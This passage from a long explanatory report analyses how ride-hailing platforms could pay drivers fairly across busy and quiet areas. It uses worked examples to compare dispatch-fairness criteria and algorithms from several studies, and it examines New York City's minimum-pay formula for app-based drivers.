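### What the models take for granted

None of these researchers tried their payment rules on working drivers. The results come from proofs and simulations, and they depend on several simplifications.

In most of these models, the platform knows how many riders will want to travel and where. Ma and colleagues assume that drivers know it too. When demand falls short of the forecast, a platform that pays a flat $9 loses money on drivers it has sent to places with no passengers. With pay per ride, the drivers lose instead. If ten drivers expect six rides at $15 and only three appear, their average pay drops from $9 to $4.50. Zhao and colleagues relax the assumption of known demand with software that learns demand from which prices riders accept. By the fiftieth day of a simulation, it brought in about 93% of the revenue possible with full knowledge.

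The models of Rheingans-Yoo and Bimpikis assume steady demand, with every period the same. Real platforms would need to vary the rate by hour, because drivers have better alternatives at some times than at others. The rate could still be equal across locations if it changed everywhere at once. But a district where a concert has just ended needs more drivers, and if every place pays the same, drivers have no reason to go there on their own. The platform would have to send them, and pay those it sent unnecessarily.

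Bimpikis and colleagues assume an unlimited supply of people willing to drive. Rheingans-Yoo and colleagues allow for a limited supply, and their simulations show that a quiet area then causes problems. In one simulation with two locations, all 200 drivers preferred the one with a tenth as many riders. To get drivers to report their preferences truthfully, the platform had to pay some of them to sit idle there. When demand in the quiet location was very low, the platform earned less than it would have by ignoring preferences. A residential suburb where many drivers live could easily fit this pattern.

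The flat-rate model assumes that every trip takes one period. Paying $9 per quarter hour would account for different trip lengths, so a 45-minute trip would pay $27. Vehicle costs are harder to account for because they depend on distance. At 60 cents a mile, a driver who covers three miles of city streets in a quarter hour spends $1.80, while one who covers seven and a half miles of suburban road spends $4.50. After these costs, the same $9 leaves them with $7.20 and $4.50. A workable version would also need a payment per mile. The Ma and Zhao models include driving costs, but the other two do not.

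### How high the equal amount is

Pay can be equal across locations and still be low. In the flat-rate model, W is set by the outside option, because a revenue-maximising platform has no reason to pay drivers more than they could earn elsewhere. If they could earn $16 an hour in other work, W would be $4, and drivers would earn $16 an hour in every location. Drivers in a centre that now pays $36 an hour would lose more than half their income, and those at the edge might also earn less.

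The condition would hold at $9 as well as at $4, so a city or a drivers' union could accept the principle and bargain over the amount. But a generous rate would attract more drivers than the platform needed, so the platform would have to limit who could log on. If it paid by the ride and set no limit, new drivers would lengthen everyone's wait between rides until the gain in earnings disappeared, as happened after Uber's fare increases.

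The platform also keeps the value a driver gets from working in a favourite place, which Rheingans-Yoo and colleagues describe as "extracted by the platform". If Rosa spends 20 of the 32 quarter-hours in an eight-hour shift in the centre, she takes home $20 less than a driver with no preference who works the same hours. The platform could instead pay her $9 in the centre and $10 elsewhere. Every place would still be equally worthwhile to her, and she would keep that value.

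This deduction is hard to defend when drivers prefer an area for reasons such as safety, which influenced where the drivers in Cook and colleagues' study worked. Under this rule, a woman who preferred an area because she felt safe there would earn less for working in it.

If drivers outside the Twin Cities like working near home, part of the measured pay gap could be a compensating differential and not a disadvantage. Lower wages in other local jobs could also explain part of it. But for preferences to explain the whole gap after vehicle costs, those drivers would have to value staying in their area at about $5 an hour, when they kept only about $9. That seems too high, particularly for drivers who could easily reach the Twin Cities.

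### The same average, different swings

Drivers with the same expected pay can differ in how much their actual pay varies. Suppose a platform pays only for rides and sets the amounts so that every quarter-hour is worth $9 on average. One driver spends an eight-hour shift in the centre and another spends hers at the edge, and each driver's earnings in one quarter-hour are independent of her earnings in the last.

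| | Centre | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a ride each quarter-hour | 80% | 25% |
| Pay per ride | $11.25 | $36.00 |
| Average pay for the shift | $288 | $288 |
| Typical deviation from that average | $25 | $88 |

The driver at the edge would make half the average or less on about one shift in 14. Over a week of five shifts, her pay would typically be within about 14% of $1,440, compared with 4% for the driver in the centre. Real swings would probably be larger, because quiet spells tend to last longer than a quarter of an hour.

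The flat rate gives both drivers $288 every time, and in the model it costs the platform no more on average than paying by the ride. But the platform also pays for every empty quarter-hour, including those of a driver who is ignoring the app, so it would have to check that drivers were going where it sent them.

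## Criteria for fair income among drivers, and dispatch rules that apply them

To pay drivers equally across locations, a platform has to change its rates for trips or waiting time. It can also even out incomes without changing its rates, by giving the next good trip to a driver whose income has fallen behind. It then needs a measure of who is behind, and the answer depends on which reasonable measure it uses.

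### Four criteria and three drivers

In these definitions, U is a driver's income over some period, T is the time she was active, M is the miles she drove without a passenger and c is the cost per mile.

- Equal total income: U is the same for every driver.
- Income proportional to active time: U ÷ T is the same for every driver.
- Lowest earner first: the platform makes the smallest U as large as it can.
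- Equal net income after empty miles: (U − c × M) ÷ T is the same for every driver.

The definitions of equal totals and proportional income come from *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets* (Sühr, Biega and colleagues, 2019). Both apply to income over time rather than to each match, so a driver who gets less than her share today can make it up later in the week or month.

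The equal-totals and lowest-earner-first criteria can conflict. Suppose one dispatch plan leaves three drivers with $150 each and another leaves them with $160, $200 and $260. The first plan is equal, but the lowest earner makes $10 more under the second.

The larger disagreements are about what to count. In this example, three drivers could take a good trip. Driver C has driven 60 more empty miles than the others would have in the same hours, at a cost of 70 cents a mile.

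| | Driver A | Driver B | Driver C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross pay | $220 | $100 | $150 |
| Hours online | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Gross pay per hour | $22 | $25 | $25 |
| Cost of extra empty miles | none | none | $42 |
| Net pay | $220 | $100 | $108 |
| Net pay per hour | $22 | $25 | $18 |

Equalizing total income gives the trip to B, who has made only $100, as does a rule that picks the driver with the lowest total. Equalizing gross hourly pay gives it to A, and equalizing net hourly pay gives it to C. Subtracting the cost of empty miles without dividing by hours would still favour B, because her $100 is less than C's $108.

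### Where a quiet drop-off shows up

Suppose C drove those 60 miles because two of her trips ended at the edge of the city. This kind of bad luck leaves a driver waiting for another trip and driving back empty, and the two losses show up in different measures.

Waiting lowers hourly income only if the hours include waiting time. Suppose A was engaged for 7.5 of her ten hours, B for three of her four and C for four of her six. They made $29, $33 and $37.50 per engaged hour, so C, who was stuck in quiet areas, looks the best paid. The empty drive back also takes time and so lowers income per online hour, but its cost in fuel and wear is counted only in net income.

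A dispatch rule that favors the driver with the lowest total earnings helps driver C only once her total is the lowest, and a driver who logged on half an hour ago will usually have earned less.

None of the four measures shows why a driver's income is low. The net figure would be the same for a driver the software sent to an outlying area and for one who lives there and prefers it, although the platform could tell them apart from its trip log. Dispatch also can't always raise a low income, since priority for the next trip doesn't help a driver with no requests nearby.

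### Lowest earner first across a whole city

Sühr and colleagues tested their criteria on a month of 2016 records from a taxi company in a large Asian city, covering 1,462 drivers and 231,268 trips. In every case they checked, the company had sent the nearest free taxi. At any moment there were 200 to 650 free drivers and at most 75 requests, and drivers were busy about a fifth of the time. Half the drivers together earned 28% of the total income, while the top fifth earned 40%.

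The researchers measured a driver's income as the kilometres she drove with passengers minus the kilometres she drove to reach them. They then replayed the month under several rules:

- The lowest-earner rule lets the driver with the smallest total choose first, from all the requests in the city. She takes the most valuable trip and sits out the round if every trip would lose her money. One version ranks drivers by total income and another by income per active hour.
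- The optimised rule considers the whole batch at once. It tries to shrink the gap between each driver and the best-paid driver so far, and a setting called λ decides how much this matters compared with short pickups. At λ = 1 only the drivers' gaps count, and at 0.5 both count equally.

The last two columns of the table give the coefficient of variation across drivers, calculated from the inequality index that Sühr and colleagues report.

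| Rule | Drivers' combined income | Median pickup distance | Spread of monthly income | Spread of hourly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest driver | baseline | 1.0 km | 52% | 41% |
| Lowest total first | −41% | 3.9 km | 3% | 36% |
| Lowest hourly income first | −42% | 3.9 km | 29% | 7% |
| Optimised for totals, λ = 1 | +0.3% | 1.1 km | 49% | 39% |
| Optimised for hourly income, λ = 0.5 | +1.0% | 1.0 km | 52% | 41% |
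| Optimised for hourly income, λ = 1 | −2.7% | 1.3 km | 86% | 95% |

Putting the lowest total first made monthly incomes almost identical but caused a very large loss. Every passenger still got a ride, so fares didn't fall. The whole loss came from longer pickups, which averaged 4.6 kilometres instead of 1.6. At 20 kilometres an hour, the median passenger would wait about 12 minutes for the car to arrive instead of three.

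The 41% probably overstates how much money drivers would lose, because the researchers assumed that an unpaid kilometre costs as much as a paid one earns. If it cost 30% of that, the same distances would imply a loss of about 11%.

Equalizing drivers' total income also meant that those who stayed active longer earned less per hour. Sühr and colleagues concluded that a fair rule should aim at hourly income instead.

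In the last row, optimising hard for hourly income more than doubled its spread. The software compared everyone with the best hourly income so far, and once a driver with a very high figure had gone offline, nobody could catch up with her. A trip also raises the average more for someone who has hardly worked. Eight kilometres adds 0.08 per round to the average of a driver with 100 active rounds but only 0.008 to that of a driver with 1,000. The easiest way to shrink the measured gaps was therefore to keep giving trips to newcomers, and drivers with long hours ended up earning close to nothing per hour. The researchers suggest comparing drivers only with others who are free at that moment.

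The milder setting avoided the damage, but it raised drivers' combined income and shortened pickups only slightly, and it reduced the index of hourly inequality among drivers by less than 1%.

### A floor under the lowest earner

In *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in On-Demand Ridesourcing*, Lesmana, Zhang and Bei (2019) seek a compromise between the two goals. They measure a trip's value to a driver as the length of the ride, in seconds, minus the time it takes to reach the passenger. For each batch of requests, the software works out one plan that maximizes drivers' combined value and another that makes the lowest earner's total, including past earnings, as high as possible.

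The platform then sets a floor at a share λ of that highest possible minimum. The software starts with the high-value plan, finds a driver below the floor, and gives her the trip she would have under the fair plan. If another driver held that trip, he takes his own trip from the fair plan, which may displace someone else, and so on until no one is displaced.

Lesmana and colleagues prove that the result keeps at least

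2 ÷ (2 + λ) × (highest combined value − n × Δ)

where n is the number of drivers and Δ is the largest difference in value between two drivers who could serve the same request, which comes down to pickup time. Ignoring the Δ term, the platform is sure to keep 80% of the value with a floor at half the possible minimum and 67% with the floor at its highest. They also prove that no method can guarantee more.

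In practice the loss was far smaller. For a deliberately difficult test, the researchers took requests from 30 seconds of a Manhattan evening in May 2013 and gave a sixth of the drivers much lower past earnings than the rest. Maximizing the lowest total raised it from 51 to 328 and reduced the combined value by less than 6%. On other days and settings, the loss was often under 1%. The combined value includes what drivers had earned before the batch, which no assignment can change, so the percentage loss on the new trips alone must have been larger.

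They then ran 2,000 cars from 5 pm to 7 pm on ten days, with a new batch every 30 seconds. The lowest total rose substantially, and the loss was negligible.

However, the researchers had removed trips that ended where few passengers were likely to need a pickup, because cars in their simulation wait where they drop someone off and could have been stuck there for good. These trips were fewer than 4% of the total, but they are the ones that send drivers to quiet areas.

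Leaving stranded drivers in would have exposed a weakness in the rule, which makes the lowest income as high as possible. Suppose one driver has earned $60 and has no request within reach, while everyone else has earned more. The highest possible minimum is then $60. Every driver already meets it, so the software does nothing for a driver with $65 who could easily have taken a better trip. Moving on to the next-lowest driver whenever the lowest can't gain would fix this.

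The rule also doesn't account for hours worked. This caused no problem in a test where all the drivers started together, but on a real platform, drivers who had just logged on would keep getting priority over those at the end of a long shift.

### Couriers kept in their zones

The clearest evidence linking location to unequal pay comes from food delivery. In *FairFoody*, Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2022) ran six days of real orders from a major delivery company in three Indian cities through an existing assignment method and calculated what each courier would have earned. The figures are therefore simulated earnings, not the couriers' actual pay.

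Earnings were very unequal even per hour. The times of day couriers worked didn't explain this either. In two of the cities, the top and bottom quarters of earners worked similar hours of the day, and in the third, the bottom quarter worked more at lunchtime, when orders are plentiful.

The two groups differed in where they worked. In one city, the best-paid couriers delivered mostly in the west, which had more orders, and the worst-paid mostly in the east. Couriers there typically work from a chosen zone. A survey by Fairwork, a non-profit that studies conditions on platforms, found that when a delivery took couriers outside their zone, they got no order for the return journey and paid for the fuel themselves.

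Gupta and colleagues considered paying every courier the same total and always giving the next order to the lowest earner. They rejected both for reasons familiar from the three-driver example, since neither takes account of hours. They settled on income in proportion to time, appealing to an argument by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin that a fair system removes differences due to luck but not those due to choice or hard work. Their measure is

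income rate = (w₁ × time driving for orders + w₂ × time waiting at restaurants) ÷ time available

where w₁ and w₂ are the company's pay rates. A courier who drives for 13 minutes and waits for two, out of 25 minutes available, at rates of 1 and 0.8, scores 0.584. The empty ride back counts as available time, so it lowers the score, but the fuel does not.

FairFoody drops the zones and tries to shrink the gap between the highest and lowest income rates. To keep food from arriving late, it excludes couriers whose distance from the restaurant is more than a set multiple of the nearest courier's. The paper reports income distributions up to ten times more equal than under the methods it was compared with, and little effect on customers.

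The distance limit is strictest where couriers are most plentiful. If the multiple is two and the nearest courier is 300 metres away, nobody beyond 600 metres can get the order. A courier waiting in the quiet east cannot get an order in the busy west until a delivery takes her there. Removing the zones helps because she can then stay there and keep working.

### An added score for drivers below the average

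Platforms such as Lyft and Didi already choose matches by score. Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh (2023), in *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems*, show how to add fairness to such a system without rebuilding it. The new score is

new score = old score + δ × (average − driver's income) × value of the trip

- The old score is the trip's immediate value plus the expected value of where it leaves the driver.
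- The driver's income is what she has earned so far, divided by what the top earner has made, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- The average is the mean of these figures for all drivers. The bracket is positive for a driver below the average and negative for one above it.
- Multiplying by the value of the trip makes the adjustment larger for better trips, since those do more to close the gap.
- δ is the weight that the platform gives to equality. At zero, nothing changes.

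The researchers derive the formula from the variance of drivers' incomes. It nudges each batch in the direction that reduces the variance fastest.

Suppose a $15 trip comes up when the top earner has made $200 and the average is $120, which is 0.6 on the scaled measure. Leo is closer to the passenger than Mina, and δ is 1.

| | Mina | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Earned so far | $60 | $160 |
| Scaled income | 0.3 | 0.8 |
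| Old score | 13 | 20 |
| Added score | +4.5 | −3 |
| New score | 17.5 | 17 |
| New score without penalties | 17.5 | 20 |

Mina gets the trip only because Leo lost points. The last row shows a version of the rule that helps drivers below the average but never penalises those above it. Leo keeps the trip under that version unless the platform raises δ.

If one exceptional driver had made $400 instead of $200 and the average had stayed the same, the scaling would have halved every gap and shrunk Mina's bonus to 2.25, even though she would have been no better off.

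Kumar and colleagues tested the method on 24 hours of Manhattan taxi requests, with 1,000 cars that could each carry several passengers at once. They counted every request as worth 1, so a driver's income was the number of requests served. Adding the score to three existing dispatch systems made incomes more equal while keeping the share of requests served above 95% of its original level. The score had no effect in a fourth system, where each car picked its own trips, because it raises the value of all equally valuable trips by the same amount for a given driver. It can therefore change which driver gets a trip but not which trip a driver prefers.

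The version without penalties generally lost fewer rides for the same gain in equality, but only the version with penalties could reach the most equal outcomes.

They also added a corresponding term for passengers, which gives extra points to requests on routes (origin-destination pairs) that the system has served less often than average. If the system serves 50% of requests on one route and 70% on average, a request on that route gains 0.2 times a weight β. This is one of the few dispatch rules that directly raise the priority of underserved areas. Of 175 combinations of settings for the two terms, 15 beat the original system on the share of requests served and on all four measures of equality, and all 15 used small weights.

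The two terms could also work against each other. With a large δ, the highest-value trips go to the lowest earners, and the bonus doesn't depend on where a trip ends. A low earner might get a long, well-paid ride to the outskirts and then sit idle there. The old score includes the value of the destination, but that counts for less as δ grows. The Manhattan test couldn't reveal this because every request in it had the same value.

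### Matching and moving drivers together

Because a dispatch rule can reach only drivers who are near a request, later systems also decide where idle drivers should go. *LLM-ODDR* (Lyu, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, JDRL, which Sun and colleagues (2022) trained. JDRL groups possible trips and destinations so that it has fewer options to learn about, and it balances long-term efficiency against the income of the worst-off drivers. The test covered 13 million real orders. A successor by the same group works within a fixed budget.

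Lyu and colleagues replaced the scoring formulas with a language model. One step rates each request by its fare, how long the passenger has waited and how busy the destination has been. The model then chooses a driver from a list of those nearby, which gives each driver's income so far, completed trips and idle time. Its instructions include "ensuring fairness among drivers". A last step sends drivers who have been idle too long to nearby areas with more requests than cars.

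The researchers simulated fleets of 100 to 500 drivers using Manhattan taxi records from July 2015. Dispatching with a language model brought in 3.7% to 9.4% more in fares than the best method without one. Replacing the model's choice of driver with a standard matching method reduced fares by 3.6% with 100 drivers and 5.9% with 500. The dispatcher instructed to consider fairness therefore brought in more money than the one that wasn't, but its choices also depended on many other factors, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fairness instruction.

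There is less evidence on equality. Lyu and colleagues compare the distributions of driver income that several language models produce in a test with 100 drivers, but they discuss mainly the median, which doesn't measure the spread. The system served only about a third of requests in that test. When passengers are this plentiful, incomes tend to be fairly equal anyway, as in Bokányi and Hannák's simulation, unless drivers get stranded.

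The larger models also took 17 to 30 seconds per decision, several times as long as Didi's batches. An instruction in words has no fixed weight, and the same inputs can produce different choices. A driver could not find out exactly how much her low income had counted, whereas the formula in Kumar and colleagues' paper would give her a number.

In *RideSkill*, Zhao, Tong and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write and improve the programs that score trips and choose where idle cars go. (A different Zhao led the team that proposed pooling fares in Wuhan.) The finished programs run without the language model, so they can work in real time. RideSkill is for rides shared by several passengers, and the researchers tested it on Manhattan taxi records from April 2026.

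Its fairness rule multiplies all of a driver's scores by

multiplier = e^(−ρ × z)

where z is how many standard deviations her income is above the average, and ρ is the strength of the rule. At a strength of 0.25, a driver one standard deviation below the average gets a multiplier of 1.28 and one the same distance above it gets 0.78. RideSkill rates each trip against the others a driver could take, so trips that are worse than her average score below zero, and a high multiplier pushes those further down. Low earners get first pick of the trips that suit them instead of more trips of every kind.

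The table shows evening results for fleets of 800 to 1,200 cars. The reward is the platform's own score for how well the system does, and the spreads are standard deviations across cars.

| Strength of the rule | Reward | Spread in orders | Spread in distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without repositioning: 0 | 9,328 | 1.84 | 2,114 m |
| Without repositioning: 0.25 | 9,361 | 1.64 | 1,904 m |
| Without repositioning: 1.0 | 9,363 | 1.75 | 1,710 m |
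| With repositioning: 0 | 9,470 | 1.66 | 957 m |
| With repositioning: 0.25 | 9,412 | 1.63 | 1,057 m |
| With repositioning: 1.0 | 9,306 | 1.85 | 1,119 m |

Moving idle cars, without any fairness rule, reduced the spread in orders by about as much as the best multiplier did and cut the spread in distance by more than half. Adding a strong fairness rule made orders less equal again and lowered the reward by 1.7%. According to the researchers, moving idle cars narrows these gaps because idle drivers usually have low incomes and the software sends them to where passengers are.

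None of these figures measures earnings in money. The spread in orders, which fell by only 10%, is a better guide to income than the halved spread in distance. Total distance appears to include empty driving, so sending idle cars across town would bring their mileage closer to that of busy cars even if they earned nothing more.

### When the move is towards a quiet area

Repositioning evened out incomes in RideSkill because the software moved low earners to busy places. A platform trying to improve service in an underserved district might have to send drivers away from busy places instead. That would work against income equality, because the drivers free to go are mostly those who have earned least.

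Suppose Nadia has made $90 today and Tom $150, and both are idle in the centre. Over the next two hours, a driver can expect to earn $50 in the centre or $30 in an outlying district that needs one car.

| | Nadia's total | Tom's total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stay in the centre | $140 | $200 | $60 |
| Nadia goes | $120 | $200 | $80 |
| Tom goes | $140 | $180 | $40 |
| Nadia goes and gets $20 for it | $140 | $200 | $60 |

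Sending Tom, the higher earner, would narrow the gap, but he has good reason to refuse. Sending Nadia would widen it unless the platform paid her the $20 difference, the kind of payment that makes every location equally worthwhile.

A fairness multiplier won't compensate Nadia for the drive afterwards. Her multiplier rises as her income falls, but if she is the only free driver in the district, she would get the next request anyway. The multiplier helps only once she is back among other drivers, and by then she has already paid for the drive.

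RideSkill would rarely send a driver where few people want rides, because its designers trained the repositioning program to raise the platform's reward. If a city required better service in outlying districts, the platform would have to add that requirement to the reward. Simulating such a rule and comparing the hourly net income of the drivers it sent out with that of other drivers would show who bore the cost. The simulation would have to cover a whole metropolitan area, because Manhattan has too few areas with low demand.

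### What equality costs

The loss in these studies ranges from nothing to 42%. Much of the difference comes from how far away the favoured driver can be. Sühr and colleagues let the lowest earner choose any passenger in the city, and pickups became almost three times as long. Lesmana and colleagues considered only cars that could reach the passenger within two and a half to three and a half minutes, and Lyu and colleagues set a limit of 950 metres. A lowest-earner rule also appeared to cause almost no loss in Bokányi and Hannák's simulation, which had a one-kilometre limit.

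A short pickup limit keeps passengers from waiting long, but it also restricts how much the platform can help a driver. If six cars are within reach of a passenger, the software can favour the worst off of the six, who may still be better off than most drivers on the other side of town. Incomes then become more equal mainly within neighbourhoods. The gap between the centre and the edge would remain, and it matters more to a driver who works the edge every day.

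Making drivers' incomes more equal sometimes appears to leave overall performance unchanged or even improve it, as in the 15 settings that beat the original system in Kumar and colleagues' test. This is plausible when the lowest earner is waiting in an area with little demand, since giving her a trip puts an idle car back to work. The apparent gain can also reflect a weak starting point. In Sühr and colleagues' data, the optimised rule with no weight on drivers' incomes raised their combined income by 1% because it considered whole batches instead of one request at a time. Sühr and colleagues also warn that the shorter pickups they found may be peculiar to their data.

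Who loses out under a fair-income rule depends on how busy the city is. When drivers outnumber requests, as they did in the taxi data, a rule that favours one driver takes a trip from another, and passengers wait longer. When requests outnumber drivers, almost every driver has a trip, and the software can choose which passengers to leave unserved. Passengers in quiet areas are then the most likely to go unserved, because trips there usually score lower.

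### Skill and choosiness

A rule that evens out hourly income takes trips away from drivers who earn more for any reason, including being good at the job. A driver who has learned which streets to wait on, or which trips to turn down, might make $27 an hour when the average is $23. Under Kumar and colleagues' rule, she loses points on every trip. The version without penalties doesn't solve this, because it leaves her score the same but raises the scores of other drivers competing for the same trips.

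But part of her advantage may come at other drivers' expense. When she turns down a badly paid trip, another driver takes it or the passenger waits. Dworkin's distinction between luck and choice doesn't settle the matter either, because a driver's earnings depend on both. Cook and colleagues found that the gap between men's and women's pay at Uber came partly from experience and partly from where drivers lived. A rule that equalised hourly pay would close that gap, whether or not anyone was responsible for each part of it.

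*Subgroup Fairness in Two-Sided Markets* (2021) proposes a matching system that evens out pay per hour worked, both between groups, such as men and women, and within each group. The platform would need to know which group each driver belongs to.

### Turning trips down to gain priority

An hourly rule can also reward drivers for refusing trips, because staying online without earning lowers their hourly income. Suppose the average is $23 an hour and a driver has made $100 in four hours, or $25 an hour. If she refuses every trip for another hour, her income falls to $20 an hour and she gets a bonus on the next trip.

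She would hardly do this on purpose, since the lost hour costs her about $23. But some drivers would get the bonus without giving anything up. A driver might leave the app on while shopping. Another might wait for Uber requests while carrying a Lyft passenger, and Uber would record no income for that time. The second case would be common in a city like Toronto, where most drivers have used both apps.

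The platform could stop counting a driver's waiting time when she refuses a trip, much as Uber and Lyft's records for Minnesota did. But a driver who refused a fifteen-minute pickup for a ten-minute ride would then lose credit for the time she had already waited, and the rule would no longer measure how long she went without work. A compromise would be to stop counting only when she refuses a trip that pays at least the going rate after accounting for the pickup and the empty drive back. The platform would have to calculate that net rate for every offer, but it would need to do so for the fourth criterion anyway.

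Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that drivers might decline the trips the software assigns them. Refusals would weaken the rule, because if the lowest earner turns down a four-kilometre pickup, the passenger has waited for nothing and the software has to assign the trip again.

### Unequal hours and unequal effort

Under equal totals, every driver receives the same income regardless of how much they work. The three drivers in the example earned $470 between them, so an equal split gives each about $157. A then makes $15.70 an hour for a ten-hour day, while B makes $39 an hour for four hours. Drivers who understood the rule would have a reason to log off early.

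Dividing by time removes that incentive, but it treats all hours alike. At Platform X, the average driver gave up far more to work late at night than in the morning. If dispatch pushed every driver towards the same average, it would take trips away from night drivers because they earn more, and fewer people would drive at night. Comparing drivers only with others online at the same time would avoid this and also keep newcomers from distorting the comparison as they did in the taxi data.

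Kumar and colleagues assume that every driver works all 24 hours, so their test can't show how their formula treats drivers who work different hours. Because the formula compares total incomes, a platform that adopted it unchanged would favour part-time drivers. Using each driver's income per online hour instead would be a small change to the software, but it would raise the problem of drivers who refuse trips while online.

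### Steady income and real drivers

More equal incomes are not necessarily steadier, since a rule can equalise monthly totals and still leave a driver with two bad weeks. A rule applied hour by hour should remove some of the effect of luck on each driver's weekly income, because anyone who falls behind soon gets priority. It can't help when the whole city is slow and everyone earns less. The studies report how much income differed between drivers but not how much each driver's income varied from week to week, although Sühr and colleagues' month of records would have been long enough to show it.

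All of the evidence in these papers on the effects of fairness rules comes from replays and simulations in which drivers accept the trips they are given and keep the same hours whatever they earn. In real cities, drivers refuse trips, switch apps and go home. A platform could test a rule by turning it on and off for everyone, as Lyft did with its matching system, but for a week at a time in several similar cities.

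The test should compare each driver's net hourly income, how much it varies from week to week, pickup times, and the share of offers that drivers refuse. It should report these separately for drivers who live or usually work on the outskirts. If refusals rise when the rule is on, drivers have probably learned that refusing trips improves their place in the queue.

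## Minimum pay rules and the cost of waiting and returning empty

Dispatch rules can't help drivers who have no requests nearby, but a minimum-pay rule can make the platform pay for some of their waiting time. How much of this pay reaches drivers in quiet areas depends on which of their hours the rule counts.

### Which hours a floor covers

Suppose a city wants drivers to make at least $20 an hour before vehicle costs, and its drivers have a passenger for 53.3% of their online time on average. It could write the rule in three ways:

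- Engaged-time floor: the platform owes $20 for each hour between accepting a trip and dropping the passenger off.
- Per-trip floor: the platform owes $37.52 for each hour with a passenger, which is $20 ÷ 0.533. A driver with average utilisation then makes $20 for every hour online.
- Individual hourly floor: the platform adds up each driver's own online hours and tops up her pay if it comes to less than $20 an hour.

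The table shows the minimum that two drivers would get for ten hours online.

| | Quiet district | Busy district |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with a passenger | 4 | 6.5 |
| Hours driving to pickups | 1 | 1 |
| Hours waiting or returning empty | 5 | 2.5 |
| Engaged-time floor | $100 | $150 |
| Per-trip floor | $150 | $244 |
| Individual hourly floor | $200 | $200 |

Only the individual floor gives both drivers the same minimum. It is also the riskiest for the platform, which owes another $20 for every extra hour a driver stays online, even if there is no passenger for her.

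The top-up also depends on the period over which earnings are compared with the minimum. Under a $20 hourly minimum, a driver who makes $35 in one hour and $5 in the next gets a $15 top-up if the rule looks at each hour separately, and nothing if it looks at both together. A weekly comparison protects her from a bad week but lets the platform use high earnings on Friday night to offset low earnings on Tuesday. A per-trip rule prevents this because every trip has to meet the minimum, but a driver who gets no trips earns nothing.

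### New York's formula

New York City's floor for Uber and Lyft drivers works by the trip. The city's Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) introduced it in February 2019. The aim was to leave drivers $17.22 an hour after vehicle costs, which Parrott and Reich (2025), in *An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-Based Drivers*, call the independent contractor's equivalent of a $15 wage. The formula is now

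minimum pay = miles × (cost per mile ÷ 68.5%) + minutes × (target pay per minute ÷ 53.3%)

Miles and minutes count only while the passenger is in the car. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) reports industry-wide utilisation rates for May 2023 to April 2024. Drivers had a passenger for 53.3% of their online time and 68.5% of the distance they drove. The distance figure is higher because drivers can park while they wait.

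Dividing trip pay by the utilisation rate, the share of working time that drivers have a passenger, compensates them for time without one. In TLC's example, drivers have a passenger half the time, so a trip that would earn $20 for the ride alone must pay $40.

The table shows the rates in force since 1 March 2026, from the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026). These rates already include the division. Drivers of wheelchair-accessible cars get more per mile.

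| | Within the city | Outside the city |
|---|---|---|
| Per mile | $1.283 | $1.757 |
| Per minute | $0.681 | $0.725 |

Under the minimum rates, a 7.5-mile, 30-minute trip within the city must pay at least $30.05. The rates imply an allowance of about 88 cents for every mile driven, with or without a passenger, and $21.78 for every hour online.

Uber and Lyft dispute the allowance for car expenses, which James Parrott calculated for the TLC from public data and a survey with a usable response rate of 4.8%. For drivers who own their cars, his expense items total about 74 cents a mile, compared with 52 cents in a study by Uber's consultant HR&A. Most of the difference is in the cost of buying the vehicle. If HR&A is right, owners keep more than the $21.78.

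### The formula in a quiet district

In this example, three drivers each cover ten miles in an hour online and carry passengers at the same speed. A driver in a quiet area who has a passenger for 40% of her time gets 40 ÷ 53.3, or 75%, of the intended hourly pay.

| | Busy district | City average | Quiet district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with a passenger | 65% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Minimum pay for time | $26.56 | $21.78 | $16.34 |
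| Minimum pay for miles | $10.72 | $8.79 | $6.60 |
| Cost of ten miles | $8.79 | $8.79 | $8.79 |
| Left after costs | $28.49 | $21.78 | $14.15 |

After costs, the driver in the quiet district keeps 65% of the target. The formula achieves what TLC intended, but only on average, because the minimum pay for a minute with a passenger is the same everywhere in the city. Where the minimum sets pay in both places, the busier driver's pay is higher by the full difference in utilisation.

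The pay floor may still narrow the gap somewhat, because if surge already lifts downtown pay above the minimum, the floor raises pay only in the quieter place.

TLC could use a separate utilisation rate for each district. In a quiet district with 40% utilisation, the time rate would be about 91 cents a minute instead of 68. The higher rate would have to apply to trips that end in that district, because the driver's wait starts there. Platforms would then pay more for the trips they already have least reason to serve, and might raise fares there or leave more requests unanswered unless the city also required a minimum level of service.

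### Trips that leave the city

The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) uses a citywide average utilisation rate for all miles and minutes except those outside the city, for which it assumes 50% (*Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules*, 2025). At that rate, a driver has one unpaid mile and one unpaid minute for each paid one, as when returning empty by the same route.

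Suppose a trip includes 10 miles and 20 minutes beyond the city line, and the driver takes another 20 minutes to return to the line empty.

| | Out-of-town rates | City rates |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum pay | $32.07 | $26.45 |
| Cost of 20 miles | $17.57 | $17.57 |
| Left for 40 minutes | $14.50 | $8.88 |
| Per hour | $21.75 | $13.32 |

The special rates bring the driver's pay back almost exactly to the target. They include no pay for waiting outside the city, but a driver who heads straight back doesn't need it.

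This is one of the few rules anywhere that pay for the empty return, but it covers only trips that leave the city. A driver who takes a passenger ten miles to the far end of Staten Island, which is part of the city, and comes back empty is paid the rate in the second column. TLC could apply the 50% rate to any drop-off from which drivers usually return without a passenger, and could identify those places from its trip records.

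### Pay, fares and trips after 2019

The main study of the rule's first year is *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* (Koustas, Parrott and Reich, 2020), which uses TLC's records of nearly 500 million trips. Parrott and Reich had evaluated the policy for TLC before it took effect.

| | June 2018 | June 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver pay per trip | $14.87 | $16.20 | +8.9% |
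| Average gross pay per hour online | $28.27 | $30.75 | +8.8% |
| Average gross pay per week | $918 | $994 | +8.2% |
| Average passenger wait | 5.8 minutes | 4.8 minutes | −17.6% |
| Companies' average commission | 15% | 12.5% | −16.7% |

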